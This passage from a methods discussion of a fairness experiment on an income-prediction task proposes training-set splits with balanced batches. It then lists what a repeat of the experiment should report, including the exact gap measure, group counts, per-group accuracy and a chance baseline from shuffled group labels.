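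With the income task, a researcher could set aside 100,000 people for testing, which would lower the gap expected from chance alone to about 0.25 points, and divide part of the rest into 21 non-overlapping training sets of 2,500. The groups are fairly even in size, but the researcher could sample the training sets at 50/50, 80/20 or 90/10 splits and leave the test set unchanged. This would show whether balanced batches reduce the gap more when group sizes are more unequal.

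### What a repeat of the experiment should report

With the following information, readers could distinguish a fairer model from one with less varied predictions or a lucky test set:

- The exact gap measure, including the threshold, any constant added to the group sizes, and whether the absolute value comes before or after averaging. Reporting gaps in both mean scores and yes/no predictions would require no extra training.
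- The number of people from each group in the training set, the test set and a typical batch, along with the coding of race and the number of distinct people across all runs.
- The spread of scores within each group and each group's positive rate. These would expose constant or tightly packed predictions.
- The variation in the gap between data draws and between seeds on the same data, with a separate figure for the difference between ordinary and balanced batches.
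- Accuracy overall and for each group, next to the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label.
- A chance baseline for every model, calculated by shuffling the group labels in the test set many times and averaging the resulting gaps. Shuffling keeps the model's actual predictions and the group sizes but removes any real link between them, so it gives the right floor for either measure.
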